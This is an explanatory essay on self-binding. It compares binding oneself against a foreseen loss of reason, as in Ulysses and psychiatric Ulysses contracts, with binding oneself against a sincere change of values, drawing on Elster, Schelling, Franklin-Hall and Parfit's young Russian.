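# Self-binding against a foreseen loss of reason and against a foreseen change of values

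## What is self-binding, and what two reasons do people give for it?

Self-binding means acting now to remove an option that one expects to want later, delay it or make it less attractive. A smoker binds herself when she throws away her cigarettes, as does a drinker who hands his car keys to a friend before the first glass. Many writers call this precommitment. People usually do it for one of two reasons. Some expect to lose their reason for a time and want protection from what they will do in that state. Others expect to go on reasoning well, but from values that they now reject. Discussions of the first case nearly always start from an episode in Greek epic whose details bear on the argument.

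### Ulysses and the sirens

In A. T. Murray's 1919 translation of Homer's *Odyssey*, the goddess Circe warns Ulysses (Odysseus in the Greek) about the sirens before he sails. Their singing beguiles everyone who hears it. Nobody who comes near in ignorance goes home again, and a heap of bones lies around the meadow where the sirens sit. Circe tells Ulysses to stop his crew's ears with wax. He may listen if he wants to, provided that the crew first tie him hand and foot to the mast, and if he begs them to free him, they must add more rope. Ulysses passes all this on to the men, but he says that Circe told him to listen, though she had left the choice to him.

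The wind drops near the island and the men row. The sirens tell Ulysses that they know everything that happened at Troy and everything that happens on earth, and they promise that a man who has heard them goes away wiser. Ulysses longs to hear more and signals with his brows for the crew to untie him. They keep rowing, and two of them get up and tie him tighter. When the song is out of earshot, the men take the wax out of their ears and untie him. A few lines later he is in command again, calming the crew, who have dropped their oars in fright at the next danger.

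Ulysses could have blocked his ears with wax, but he wanted to hear the Sirens' song and survive, so he had his men tie him to the mast. The men could also untie him, so he depended on them to follow his earlier order and ignore his later one. In a Ulysses contract, someone else likewise agrees to hold a person to her earlier decision and ignore her later attempt to cancel it. Seneca, in *On Anger*, mentions people who had behaved badly when ill and therefore left orders that nobody should obey them in sickness. Spinoza thought that kings copied Ulysses when they told their judges to apply the law even against the king's own command. Instructions that people write for their care in case of dementia raise a related but harder problem.

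### What counts as binding oneself

Most later work starts from the social theorist Jon Elster and his book *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Elster gave no single definition there. He set out five conditions, which Rothwell (2025), in *Ulysses Rebound*, a doctoral thesis on constitutions, brings together. In paraphrase:

1. The person carries out one decision at an earlier time in order to make it more likely that she will carry out another at a later time.
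2. If her act changes the options she will have later, the new set must not include the whole of the old one.
3. Her act sets up some causal process in the world outside her.
4. She meets less resistance in carrying out the earlier decision than she would have met in carrying out the later one without it.
5. She does something, as opposed to merely leaving something undone.

The first condition excludes a smoker who smokes less one day because she forgot her cigarettes at home, since she did not arrange it. The third excludes mere resolutions, because someone who has already broken several has little reason to rely on another. To illustrate the fourth, Rothwell describes a smoker who starts going to the gym to build willpower. If that takes as much willpower as giving up cigarettes, she has gained nothing.

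In *Rational Self-Commitment* (2007), the philosopher Bruno Verbeek puts Elster's view into a formula. Let A be the options a person will have later if she does nothing now, and B the options she will have if she binds herself. The formula says that B is a proper subset of A (everything in B is also in A, but something in A is missing from B), and that binding is easier than doing the preferred thing later without help. Verbeek objects to both halves. Against the first, he describes a man who attends an evening lecture so that his friends cannot call him into a bar. The man has surely bound himself, but B is not a subset of A because he has gained the lecture as well as lost the bar. This is a fair objection to the formula, but not to the second condition as Rothwell quotes it, which requires only that B not contain all of A. The man meets that condition because he has lost the bar.

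He also objects that how easy an act is doesn't affect whether it removes an option. That is true, but the fourth condition explains why self-binding is useful to someone who distrusts her later strength, because it lets her act while doing so is still easy.

The third condition has been more controversial. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron pointed out that the friend with the car keys is not a causal process in the way a lock is. The arrangement depends on the friend's judgment at midnight, which the drinker does not control. Rothwell replies that giving up control was the purpose of handing over the keys. Both points seem right, and together they show what is special about a Ulysses contract. Unlike a time lock, a friend who keeps the keys has to justify doing so to the person asking for them.

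### Elster's reasons for binding

Two decades later, Elster returned to the subject in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), whose preface separates people's reasons for binding themselves from the devices they use. The first chapter, *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), lists the reasons as passion, preference change and two kinds of time-inconsistency. The devices are removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, delaying access to it, and avoiding learning that it exists.

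Passion includes anger, craving and fear, and the sirens' song is an example. The best-known variety of time-inconsistency comes from the way people discount the future. In a common formula, a reward of size R that is D days away has a present value of R/(1 + kD), where k measures impatience. If k is 1, a person who can have 50 after ten days or 100 after fifteen values the smaller reward today at 50/11, or about 4.5, and the larger at 100/16, or about 6.3, so she plans to wait. On the ninth day the values are 50/2, or 25, and 100/7, or about 14, so she takes the smaller reward. She has learned nothing new and felt no passion in between; her choice changed because the smaller reward is now close. Elster (2015), in *Responding to irrationality*, calls such a person sophisticated if she knows this about herself, and adds that she deplores it. The other variety arises in dealings between people,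 when someone makes a threat or a promise but will no longer benefit from carrying it out when the time comes.

Preference change is different, as Verbeek shows with a Ulysses who works in an office in Troy and passes a bar called the Sirens on his way home to Penelope. In one version, Ulysses expects to weaken at the door and go in against his better judgment. In another, he expects that once his friends call, he will really prefer the bar, with his reasoning intact. On the orthodox theory of rational choice, going in would then be rational. Elster's advice, as Verbeek reports it, is to take a road home that avoids the bar in both versions. This implies that people sometimes have to protect themselves against their own future rationality. Verbeek himself thinks the right choice depends on whether Ulysses has grounds to distrust his later judgment.

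So Elster's conditions fit both versions equally well, and meeting them all doesn't show that a person's later self ought to put up with the result. For that question, it is more useful to distinguish loss of reason from a sincere change of values. Loss of reason is a state in which a person cannot form or follow a judgment by her own standards, whether for an hour or permanently. It includes overwhelming passion and the impatience of someone who deplores the choice she is about to make. A sincere change of values is a lasting change in what a person cares about, which she undergoes while she can still reason and endorses afterwards. The man outside the bar falls between the two, since he can reason but his new preference may not last the evening. Strategic threats and promises fit neither category.

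### The idealist who expects to become conservative

A young idealist expects that ordinary living and thinking will make her a conservative by fifty, and that she will be content with it. She therefore signs a deed that commits much of her later wealth to causes she believes in now, and tells her lawyer to refuse if she ever asks to cancel it. Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian nobleman is the best-known case of this kind. In the table and elsewhere, "earlier self" and "later self" mean the same human being at the time of binding and at the time the binding takes effect. These terms do not assume two persons, and Elster likewise calls talk of "future selves" metaphorical.

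| | Ulysses at the mast | The idealist at fifty |
|---|---|---|
| Can the later self reason? | Barely: he can want and signal, but he cannot act on what he knows about the bones | Yes, as well as at twenty-five |
| Does the state pass? | Yes, when the ship is out of earshot | She expects it to last |
| Will the person afterwards be glad of the binding? | Yes, and soon | Probably not, since she does not expect the old values to return |
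| Can she state reasons for wanting release? | He could repeat what the sirens promise | Yes, and many sensible people would share them |
| Who bears the cost? | Ulysses, briefly, and he also gets the benefit | The later self, for years, and perhaps her family; the benefit goes to causes she no longer supports |

Ulysses is a slightly less clear example of lost reason than the tradition suggests. Homer never describes him as raving. The sirens offer him something he values in any state of mind, and he can still signal to men who cannot hear him. The case for calling this a loss of reason is that Circe had told him where the singing leads, and he had judged that no song was worth it. The song gave him no grounds to revise that judgment, but it took away his power to act on it. In 1979, Elster concluded that Ulysses was neither fully rational nor merely passive, but weak and aware of his weakness.

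### New information and a change of persons

People who want release from a binding often say that they have learned something. Suppose the idealist discovers at thirty that the treasurer of her chosen charity is a thief. She wants to cancel the deed because of this new fact, though her reason is intact and she cares about the same things as before. Such a change of mind is a correction if the earlier self would have decided differently had she known the same thing, and here she plainly would have. Verbeek treats new information as the usual reason to reopen a plan that one should otherwise leave alone, though he adds that under time pressure the risk of a mistake can be a reason to keep to the plan anyway. Elster draws a related distinction between learning, which makes a bad tendency fade through better insight, and precautions against tendencies that persist. For example, a gambler who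 has come to understand that past rolls of the dice don't affect the next one no longer needs to be kept out of the casino to protect him from that mistake.

New information can also reach someone who has lost his reason. In Waldron's version of the party, the drinker's small child falls ill, and everyone else there is drunk or has no licence. The drinker asks for his keys back. He is in no state to drive, but what he says about the child is true, and neither he nor his friend had considered it when he handed the keys over. The friend can check the fact without trusting the drinker's judgment about what to do. Ulysses, by contrast, has no relevant new information. The sirens offer knowledge, but Circe had told him before he was bound what became of the men who went to them, and nothing in the song bears on that.

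People also confuse these two changes with replacement by another person. If Ulysses had died on the voyage and a new captain had taken over, an order to tie up the captain and ignore his pleas would have applied to a man who never gave it. No one would have lost his reason or changed his values, and the new captain may always have held his. Any justification for holding him to the order would have to be something other than his own choice.

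Elster came to think that much so-called self-binding in politics is the binding of others. In his 1979 book he had suggested that electorates bind themselves through periodic elections. By 2000 he found more truth in the historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that in politics people only ever try to bind others, and he observed that Ulysses, besides having himself tied up, put wax in the rowers' ears. Rothwell disagrees in part, arguing that a generation can have commitments it never chose, including its constitution. Even if she is right, such commitments need a different defence from Ulysses's, because he ordered his own binding and the generation did not.

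### Whose request counts

In *Ulysses Unbound* (Pelc, 2026), the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc repeats a question he asks his graduate students: how do the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust? He has given them two conflicting instructions, and the usual rule is to follow the later one, as a waiter does when a diner changes her order. A person's present decision ordinarily has authority, meaning the standing to settle what others may do to her or for her, and her past decisions have it only until she revises them. The crew and the idealist's lawyer must instead follow the earlier instruction.

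The crew can justify refusing to release Ulysses. He gave the order before he heard the song, which has since robbed him of the power to act on his own judgment, and they know that if they row on for a short while he will be himself again and agree with them. The lawyer can't give these reasons, because the woman in the lawyer's office is calm, explains what she now believes and why, and will still believe it next year. Her younger self predicted this visit and asked the lawyer to disregard it, just as Ulysses predicted his pleas, but a correct prediction that someone will ask for release does not show that the request is a bad one. To refuse, the lawyer needs some reason to rank the woman's judgment at twenty-five above her judgment at fifty. The fact that she made the first decision when she was younger is not such a reason, since a later decision ordinarily overrides an earlier one.

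## When does a foreseen loss of reason justify binding?

A psychiatrist can sometimes find a reason to rank a patient's earlier decision above her later one, though the idealist's lawyer could find none in her case. Suppose Anna has bipolar disorder, an illness in which ordinary health alternates with depression and with mania, a state of high mood, little sleep and reckless confidence. Three times she has felt so well at the start of a mania that she stopped taking her medicine. Each time she spent most of her savings within weeks and frightened her children. Now, in good health, she signs a Ulysses contract instructing her psychiatrist to treat her for up to three weeks, even if she refuses, once she has slept less than three hours a night for four nights and started drawing up business plans. A year later these signs appear, but Anna says she has never thought more clearly and doesn't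 want treatment.

*Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care* (Standing and Lawlor, 2019) divides illnesses of this kind into phases of remission, spiralling and relapse. Anna's contract takes effect during spiralling, when early signs have appeared but prompt treatment may still prevent a relapse. Some people can still think fairly well in this phase, but it is simplest to assume first that Anna has already lost her reason and to consider the milder case later.

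### Why her refusal may lack authority

A refusal ordinarily has authority because it expresses the person's own judgment. Anna can still say no, but she cannot weigh the reasons for and against. She cares about her house, but hearing that she may lose it makes no difference to her decision. In his Tanner lectures, *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), the economist Thomas Schelling compares an overexcited person's preferences to a map with some places too brightly lit, which has the same effect as leaving other parts in the dark.

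Her inability to decide takes away the authority of her refusal, but it does not by itself justify treating her, because it does not mean she has agreed to treatment. Her earlier decision supplies the missing justification. She made it about this very state, which she knew from three episodes, and out of concern for her children, her savings and her work, which she still cares about. And because mania passes, the contract binds her for three weeks at most, after which she can renew or cancel it.

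Removing the parts of this justification one at a time shows how much each contributes. Suppose first that Anna can weigh reasons. She is sleeping well, she has thought about the choice for six months, and she knows what harm the wild months do. She tells her psychiatrist that she would rather have two wild months a year than the flat life she has on the medicine. She is then in the same position as the idealist. If the psychiatrist treats her anyway, he overrides a decision as good as the one she made when she signed, and her signature does not justify the treatment.

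If this were Anna's first mania, she would have made no earlier decision about it. Doctors might still have grounds to treat her for her own safety, but they could not say that she had asked them to. Foresight can also be partial. Anna may have foreseen the mania but not the kidney disease that now makes the medicine dangerous. Her earlier arrangement did not cover the disease, just as the drinker's did not cover the news about his child. In a similar case from Schelling, a man arranges to forfeit money if anyone catches him smoking, then learns that he is terminally ill and may as well smoke. Schelling asks how anyone could design a way out of a commitment whose purpose was to have none.

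If Anna's mania never ended, she would still be unable to weigh reasons, and her old concerns might still count for something, so there would still be some case for following her earlier decision. But the treatment would last the rest of her life instead of three weeks, and she would never be able to say whether the psychiatrist had understood her. Dementia raises this problem in practice.

The remaining part is the contract's link with what Anna still cares about. Suppose she signed it ten years ago to protect a career in banking. Since then, in good health and without regret, she has left the bank to paint, but she never updated the contract. When the next mania comes, her refusal still lacks authority for the same reason as before, but the contract also lacks authority to the extent that it rests on the career. It also lacks authority if her husband pressed her into signing, because then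 it never expressed her concerns. In either case, the psychiatrist has to ask what she cared about when she was last well.

So her inability to weigh reasons and her continuing concerns provide most of the justification for binding. Foresight makes the treatment something she chose, and recovery limits what she can lose by it.

### Franklin-Hall's condition

In *Binding the Self* (2023), the philosopher Andrew Franklin-Hall compares what a person wills when she makes a self-binding contract with what she wills when it takes effect. He judges both by the values that "remain attributable to her" at the later time. In his view, she has authority to enter the contract only insofar as her earlier will expresses those values better than her later will does.

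Franklin-Hall judges the earlier and later wills by what the person values at the later time, which can differ from what she wants then. Anna wants to be left alone, but she still values her children's safety and her savings, and the contract serves these better than her refusal does. If the standard were instead the values a person held when she signed, the earlier will would nearly always prevail, and the idealist could bind her fifty-year-old self without limit. No Ulysses contract could have authority if the standard were whatever the person wants later, because the later will would always prevail.

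The idealist's deed, by contrast, lacks authority over her at fifty, because it expresses what she valued at twenty-five and her values have since changed. Her request to cancel it expresses her current values well. Franklin-Hall's condition allows a person to bind herself against a lapse from her values, but it counts against binding herself to values she will no longer hold.

The word "only" makes the comparison a requirement, but a contract that meets it may still fail for another reason, such as pressure from a relative. "Insofar as" allows a contract to have authority in part. Suppose Anna also used her contract to instruct her psychiatrist to keep her estranged sister away, and the sisters have since made up while Anna was well. The clause about her sister has then lost its authority, without affecting the authority of the clause about treatment.

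The word "attributable" is hard to apply, because Anna may say that she no longer cares about money and never really did. In a later article on dementia, in the Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy (2024), Franklin-Hall says this depends on whether it would make sense to ask the person why she changed her mind. The answer is clear for the idealist, who can explain her change at length, so nobody can insist that she is still an idealist underneath. It is less clear for Anna, because people in early mania often have plenty to say about why they have changed.

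### Self-government and authenticity

*Protecting autonomy as authenticity using Ulysses contracts* (Van Willigenburg and Delaere, 2005) reports that defenders of these contracts in psychiatry often appeal to self-government. On that view, arranging her treatment in advance is part of how Anna manages her own life. Some patients' reports fit this view. Standing and Lawlor cite interviews by Gremmen and colleagues, which found that writing such a contract had made patients more confident about coping with a future crisis.

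But someone who governs herself can presumably also repeal her own rules. Schelling points out that the person who receives a promise can release the person who made it, so someone who promises herself never to smoke can release herself whenever she wants a cigarette. If Anna governed herself when she signed the contract, she still does today, unless something has disabled her. A defender can correctly reply that the mania has disabled her, but then the loss of reason justifies the treatment, and self-government explains only why Anna would want the contract.

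Van Willigenburg and Delaere justify binding by appeal to authenticity and reject self-government as the justification. In their view, a Ulysses contract keeps a person guided by the deepest concerns that make her who she is, and so protects the possibility of her being a self at all. On this view, Anna's contract has force because her children and her work are central to her life and the mania cuts her off from them. Standing and Lawlor similarly propose asking which of two conflicting decisions better fits what the person finds meaningful.

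All three accounts support treating Anna. They come apart in other cases, and the table applies each principle to four of them.

| Case | Self-government | Authenticity | Franklin-Hall's condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, who has lost her reason, refuses the treatment she asked for | Hold her to it | Hold her to it | Hold her to it |
| A healthy man tells a weight-loss clinic to keep him until he has lost ten pounds, then wants to go home | Hold him to it, since he chose the rule knowingly | No support, because nothing central to who he is depends on it | Depends on whether staying or leaving better expresses what he values by then |
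| A composer agrees in advance to a drug, then refuses it while mildly excited because it dulls her music, which she has always put first | Hold her to it | Release her | Release her |
| The idealist at fifty asks to cancel her deed | Hold her to it, if governing oneself includes governing one's later convictions | Release her if the new convictions now make her who she is | Release her |

The composer's case shows what is wrong with relying on self-government alone. She made her decision freely and in good health, but it reflected her values poorly. Her refusal reflects them better, even though she was slightly unwell when she made it. Each decision should be judged by how well it fits her values. Her state at the time is usually good evidence of that fit, but it can mislead.

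Authenticity and Franklin-Hall's condition have different implications for the clinic case because authenticity concerns only a person's deepest commitments, whereas Franklin-Hall's condition covers values in general. They may also have different implications for the idealist. Someone who thinks authenticity matters could argue that her early convictions formed her and that at fifty she has betrayed them. To settle her case, a defender of the authenticity account has to say whether the earlier self's or the later self's deepest concerns count. Franklin-Hall says the later self's count, which makes his version more useful here.

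### Passing the legal test both times

In practice, Anna's contract takes effect before she has clearly lost her reason, perhaps on the fourth sleepless night, when she may still pass a legal test of competence. Standing and Lawlor describe the test as covering four abilities: taking in information, retaining it, reasoning to a decision and communicating the decision. They argue that even Ulysses at the mast might pass. He could say that nobody has survived the attempt to reach the Sirens so far, that this shows only that it is dangerous, and that he can think of no better death.

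Writers on Ulysses contracts call this a parity case, since the person is competent on both occasions, and they find it much more controversial than a case in which she has become incompetent. Standing and Lawlor reply that two people, or one person at two times, can both pass a test without being equally good at what it measures. They rely on Lawlor's earlier argument that competence, unlike having two legs, comes in degrees. We say, for example, that a guitarist becomes more competent with practice. Lawlor also argues that if competence has a threshold, the threshold must lie on some scale, and that this scale can only be competence itself, because understanding and reasoning ability are only parts of competence.

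If that is right, then Anna may have been more competent when she signed than she is when she refuses, even though she passes the test for competence both times. Standing and Lawlor suggest two ways to use this. A psychiatrist could compare her competence at the two times and give more weight to the decision she made when it was higher. Or he could keep a threshold but set it higher for a patient who wants to depart from a carefully considered contract, much as one might demand more of a patient whose decision is difficult or has grave consequences.

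The direct comparison would justify binding in too many cases if it were used alone. People are less competent when they have slept badly or are grieving, and many think more slowly at eighty than at thirty. A woman of thirty could then bind herself at eighty merely because she was quicker when she signed. The higher threshold is better, since it leaves Anna a standard that she can meet. But the contract cannot be the reason for making it harder to cancel when the question is whether the contract deserves to prevail. Standing and Lawlor also justify the higher threshold by Anna's history of making decisions in this state that she would never make when well. The idealist has no such history, so nobody has grounds to raise the threshold for her.

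Standing and Lawlor add an argument from soft paternalism, the view that one may interfere with a person's choice only to make sure that it is really hers. In an example they take from the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, a man is about to cross a damaged bridge and nobody can warn him by shouting. A bystander may hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he does know, the bystander must let him go. Standing and Lawlor think that Anna's psychiatrist may likewise treat her until it is clear whether she has changed her mind, and then discuss the contract with her.

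The comparison with the man at the bridge supports a temporary hold, but treating Anna is a much greater interference. A bystander can question the man in a minute, whereas the psychiatrist may have to give Anna medicine for weeks before he can have the conversation. The treatment is easier to accept because Anna, unlike the man, asked for it in advance.

### Schelling's cases

Pelc's question about which Ulysses the shipmates should trust is harder in the cases Schelling described in 1982, because the people in them often fully understand their situation. Schelling begins with Captain Ahab in an early film of *Moby-Dick*. A whale has bitten off Ahab's leg, and three sailors hold him down while the blacksmith brings a red-hot iron to seal the wound. Ahab begs them not to burn him. Until the iron touches him, he knows exactly what is at stake, perhaps better than the sailors do, and afterwards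 he bears them no grudge.

Schelling first thought this an easy case, since in Ahab's place he would have thanked the sailors. He came to doubt that this settled the question, writing that "my thanking you doesn't prove that you did right." A person who has recovered judges when he is no longer in pain and has gained from the treatment. Schelling then imagines that the other leg is infected and needs the same treatment, and asks whether he would take back his thanks for fear that the men would hear them as consent. He concludes that he has no way to weigh an hour of agony against the rest of a life, and that he is only taking sides when he favors the Ahab who wants to live.

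He distrusts onlookers in general for this reason. People considering whether to drag a sleeper out of bed are awake, and they have their own interests, since most of us prefer others to be sober and punctual. Anna's family, who have borne the consequences of three manias, are hardly impartial between the Anna who signed and the Anna who refuses.

In another of Schelling's cases, a patient who cannot tolerate anaesthetics signs a statement before witnesses telling the surgeons to finish the operation however strongly she asks them to stop. Schelling expects them to follow the statement, and even imagines them restraining her head so that she cannot speak. Yet he also asks whether such a patient should be allowed to change her mind when she discovers a pain she could not have imagined when she agreed to it, in which case her plea would partly correct her earlier decision.

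The hardest case is a patient who pleads at night for an end to an unbearable life, is relieved at midday that nobody took the plea seriously, and pleads again the next night. The patient may be in agony at night and forget it by day, or may become gloomy at night without realising that the gloom will lift at dawn. Schelling suspects that it is a mistake to look for the true self, since "both selves can be authentic", and that an outsider then has to deal fairly with two parties who want opposite things.

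In *The Just Soul*, Sebo (2014) defends a version of this conclusion. He argues that a person's day self and night self can be continuous in body, mind and life story and still stand in the circumstances of justice, the conditions under which questions of fairness arise between people. But a doctor could accept a duty to be fair to both selves and still not know which plea to grant. In *Binding Future Selves*, Matsumura (2014) objects that talk of different selves gives no principled basis for choosing between an earlier and a later decision.

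### How far a reply reaches

Schelling reports Elster's answer, which is to treat the self that plans ahead as the authentic one. Typically this self tries to restrain the other, which cares only about the present episode. The proposal fits Anna and the smoker who throws away his cigarettes, but planning ahead does not reliably show which self should have authority. Schelling mentions girls with anorexia, whose control over what they eat has become a disorder. He also warns that if the law enforced vows, the wrong self might make a vow first and protect its power to drink or to beat the children. While manic, Anna too could sign a contract forbidding all later treatment.

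A better reply looks at how the later request came about instead of searching for an authentic self. Standing and Lawlor adopt a test from Spellecy, who holds that a person has genuinely changed her mind when she has rationally reconsidered her plan. A strong new desire is not enough, because plans are meant to withstand passing desires. Standing and Lawlor give the example of Jack, who has a Ulysses contract. In one version, Jack makes an appointment with his psychiatrist, explains that he has changed his mind about treatment against his will, and cancels the contract. In the other, the police have arrested him, a friend says that he has stopped taking his medicine, and he announces only then that he no longer needs it.

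An outsider can check much of this without deciding what is good for Jack, including whether he raised the matter before the contract took effect and whether he can say what was wrong with his old reasons. Standing and Lawlor would also allow these contracts only for people who have relapsed before, and only for treatments those people have already tried and found effective. This partly answers the surgical patient's complaint, because Anna knows what mania and its treatment are like, whereas the surgical patient agreed to a pain she had never felt. But people remember past states imperfectly.

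The reply is strong in Anna's case. She never reopened the plan while she was well, and on the fourth sleepless night she cannot explain why her children's fear no longer matters. Ahab's terror likewise gives him no new reason to think his life is not worth saving, so the sailors probably judged him correctly. But he had given them no earlier instruction, and they acted on their own view of what was good for him. In the surgical patient's case, much depends on whether she had any real idea of the pain.

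The reply does not apply to the patient who pleads for death at night and for life by day. The patient may have reconsidered before each plea, and the two pleas keep alternating. Franklin-Hall's condition does not help either, because the doctor would first have to know which values remain attributable to the patient at night, which is the point in dispute.

A psychiatrist can misjudge even Anna. Because of what a relapse can destroy, Standing and Lawlor accept a small risk of treating someone who has genuinely changed her mind. This seems right for a short treatment that she has had before. If the psychiatrist is wrong, Anna loses three weeks and can then cancel the contract, whereas if a doctor wrongly grants the plea for death, the patient can't reconsider.

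## May a person bind herself against a sincere change of values?

Unlike Anna, the idealist at fifty no longer cares about what she bound herself to protect. An argument for holding her to the deed must work even though her later judgment is sound. The best-known attempt at such an argument uses a story about a landowner and his wife.

### The young Russian

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines a young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia who will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants but knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and he asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him and that, if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist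 and regard the husband who asks for her consent "only as his corrupted later self". She promises. By middle age his ideals have faded, and he asks for her consent to revoke the document and tells her that he releases her from her promise.

"Corrupted" is the young man's own word. A change of values is a corruption if it comes from influences that have no bearing on whether the new values are right, such as comfort, flattery or money. The prospect of keeping a great estate could have that effect, but nothing in the story shows that it did. The husband may have watched a neighbour give his land away and seen the village starve, so his change of mind could be a correction. Or his interest in politics may have faded with age, which would be a brute change, neither a correction nor a corruption. Parfit calls him cynical, but only in describing how things look to the wife. Nothing in the story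 suggests that the husband reasons badly, either. Parfit asks us to suppose that his wife does not take the change of mind as a sign that he can no longer make well-considered judgments.

That supposition sets the case apart from Ulysses at the mast. Parfit compares a man who makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes, even if he begs. The friend can ignore the begging because addiction clouds judgment, as the sirens' song did. Most of us believe that a person whose judgment is unclouded can release someone from any promise made to him. Parfit adds the example of a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order to the contrary. If he later tells them to disregard his earlier order and retreat, they should retreat. On this view, the wife is free of her promise as soon as her husband releases her. To think otherwise, she must believe that the man trying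 to release her is in some sense not the man to whom she made the promise.

### Connections that come in degrees

Parfit's account of personal identity provides such a sense. His *Later selves and moral principles*, the 1973 essay in which the Russian first appears, contrasts two views of what makes someone the same person over time. On the Simple View, identity is a deep fact of its own that holds either completely or not at all. On the Complex View, which Parfit accepts, identity consists only in bodily and psychological continuity.

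He then distinguishes two psychological relations. Connectedness consists of direct links between a person at two times, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an intention or keeping a character trait. Continuity is a chain of such links. A woman of fifty may remember nothing of a certain day when she was twenty, and so have no direct memory link to it. But if on each day in between she remembered the day before, there is still continuity of memory. Continuity can therefore last a whole life while the direct links become fewer and weaker.

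Parfit compares a person's life with the history of a nation. Once we know which institutions and customs survived the Norman Conquest, we need not also ask whether England itself survived. We can speak of Anglo-Saxon England and Tudor England as successive nations if that describes events better. Similarly, we can speak of a new self after a marked change in someone's character, convictions or way of life. A "later self" in Parfit's sense is therefore a person whose connections with the earlier self have become much weaker, not merely the same person at a later date.

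The wife reasons that only the young man can release her from her promise, because he is the one who received it. He regarded his ideals as essential to him, so once they were gone, a later self took his place. Her husband today is that later self, and he lacks the standing to release her. Like someone who promised a dying friend to look after his children, she has nobody left who can free her from the promise.

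Parfit notices that his theory affects the recipient and the maker of a promise differently. I can promise to help you and all your later selves, just as I can promise to help your children. But if I promise that I and all my later selves will help you, someone can object that I can commit only my present self.

Between 1973 and 1984 Parfit changed the story in small ways and became more careful about what he took it to support. In the essay the young man says "only as his later self", and the book adds the word "corrupted". The book also adds the general and a reply to the objection that people could invent new selves when it suited them. If a man says that only his past self robbed the bank this morning, others can more plausibly answer that he did. The wife, by contrast, does not choose her belief. She loves the young man she married, and Parfit insists that this makes his point more than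 a legalistic one.

In 1973 he relied on a general assumption that when a morally important fact holds to a lesser degree, we can more plausibly claim that it matters less. He stressed that this makes conclusions about promises more plausible but does not entail them. He had once used a similar principle to argue that we may care less about our distant future. By 1984 he had accepted the philosopher Shelly Kagan's criticism that anyone who rejects that conclusion will regard it as an exception to the principle, so citing the principle begs the question. The book claims that weaker connections plausibly reduce the strength of commitments, and that the wife "might plausibly" think her husband has not released her. This modest conclusion explains why a loyal woman might feel bound, but a widow can feel equally bound by wishes that her husband had no right to impose.

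### Beck's objections

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, accepts Parfit's view of promising for the sake of argument but denies that it supports Parfit's conclusion. If the older man is a different self, he cannot release the wife from a promise she made to the young man. But by the same reasoning, the young man cannot sign away land that the older man will inherit, because that would commit a different self. Parfit applies the distinction between selves to the promise but not to the land.

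Parfit could reply that he never fully accepted the principle that one self cannot bind another, and says only that it has some force. In the 1973 essay he suggests that it perhaps makes sense to believe we inherit our parents' commitments, in which case later selves could inherit commitments too. But an heir normally inherits what others owed the dead man as well as what he owed them, and can forgive what they owed. If the older man inherits the young man's commitments, he has a good claim to inherit the power to release the wife from her promise. An heir cannot cancel a promise to look after the dead man's children, because the children need looking after. If the wife's promise is like that one, the peasants' interests explain why the older man cannot release her, and the theory of selves adds little to the explanation.

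Another reply is that giving property away differs from making a promise. A father who leaves his money to a hospital does not rob his son, since the money was his to leave. If the Russian inherits at thirty, while he is still a socialist, the land is his when it passes to the peasants, and the man of fifty has lost nothing that was ever his alone. Beck says that no question of revoking the document will arise if the young man signs away only what his current self would inherit, but the man of fifty might still ask for the land back. The reply fails if the Russian loses his ideals before he inherits, and Parfit does not say which happens first.

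Beck next objects that if time has made the husband a new self, it has presumably done the same to the wife, and then her younger self's promise no longer binds her. Some twenty years pass between her promise and his request, and Parfit admits that he can remember few of his own experiences from twenty years earlier. Beck adds, with some humor, that if she is a new self, her marriage vows have lapsed too, so she is not the wife whose consent the document requires, and that she is a widow if her husband's change counts as his death.

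Parfit can fairly answer the comedy by saying that he compares such changes to birth and death only in certain ways. The law can go on counting one husband and one wife. He can also say that the mere passing of twenty years does not make a new self. In *Reasons and Persons* he warns that people can take talk of successive selves too literally, and that it suits only lives with a sharp break in them. The wife has had no such break and still has her loyalty and her love for the man she married.

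But this answer damages the main argument, because the husband's ideals faded, so he may have had no sharp break either. Parfit says that where connections weaken smoothly, we must stop talking of selves and speak directly of degrees of connection. This makes Beck's remaining objection hard to resist. The husband has lost his socialism but kept many of his memories, traits and projects, and his wife made her promise to the whole of her young husband, "not only to the socialist aspect of him". So he keeps some entitlement to release her, just as she keeps some obligation. Beck says that no one knows whether the two cancel out.

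Parfit might answer that a few connections can matter more than all the rest. Elsewhere in the book he imagines that only two things give his life meaning, the struggle for socialism and the music of Wagner, and that he is to fuse with a conservative who hates Wagner. He thinks this might be nearly as bad as death, although a fusion that changed him just as much could be welcome if it removed only faults. This plausibly explains what the young man has reason to dread, but it doesn't show that the older man lacks standing, since he may regard the loss of his socialism as the removal of a fault. When the young man calls his ideals essential, he tells his wife how much they mean to him at twenty-five, but he cannot decide in advance whether the man of fifty will still be him.

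American courts have used the same idea to reach the opposite result. In *A.Z. v. B.Z.*, a 2000 Massachusetts case that Matsumura discusses, a couple had signed forms during fertility treatment giving the wife their frozen embryos if they separated. They later divorced, and she wanted to use the remaining four over his objection. The court found no binding agreement, and added that it would not have enforced even a clear one that made a person a parent against his will. Matsumura reads this as protecting a later self from an earlier self's choice. The wife in Parfit's example appeals to the difference between selves to hold her husband to his earlier choice, so the two results support Matsumura's objection that the idea favours neither choice.

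### Preventing a wrong

A better defence of the young man needs no theory of identity. Suppose a newly qualified doctor notices that her older colleagues, who are intelligent and unashamed, have come to regard gifts from drug companies as a fair reward for long hours. She thinks the gifts harm patients by influencing what doctors prescribe, and she expects that she will come to agree with her colleagues. So she signs a contract with her clinic that permanently forbids her to accept such gifts. At fifty she sincerely disagrees with the rule. But if she was right about the harm, the contract has kept her from wronging her patients and has taken away nothing she was entitled to have.

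The young Russian can argue the same way. If keeping the land would be a serious wrong to the peasants, he may act now to stop himself from keeping it. This holds whether the man of fifty is the same person, a later self or a stranger, because we may often prevent serious wrongs no matter who is about to commit them. Parfit says, in discussing paternalism, that we believe we have a general right to prevent people from acting wrongly, though perhaps not in minor matters.

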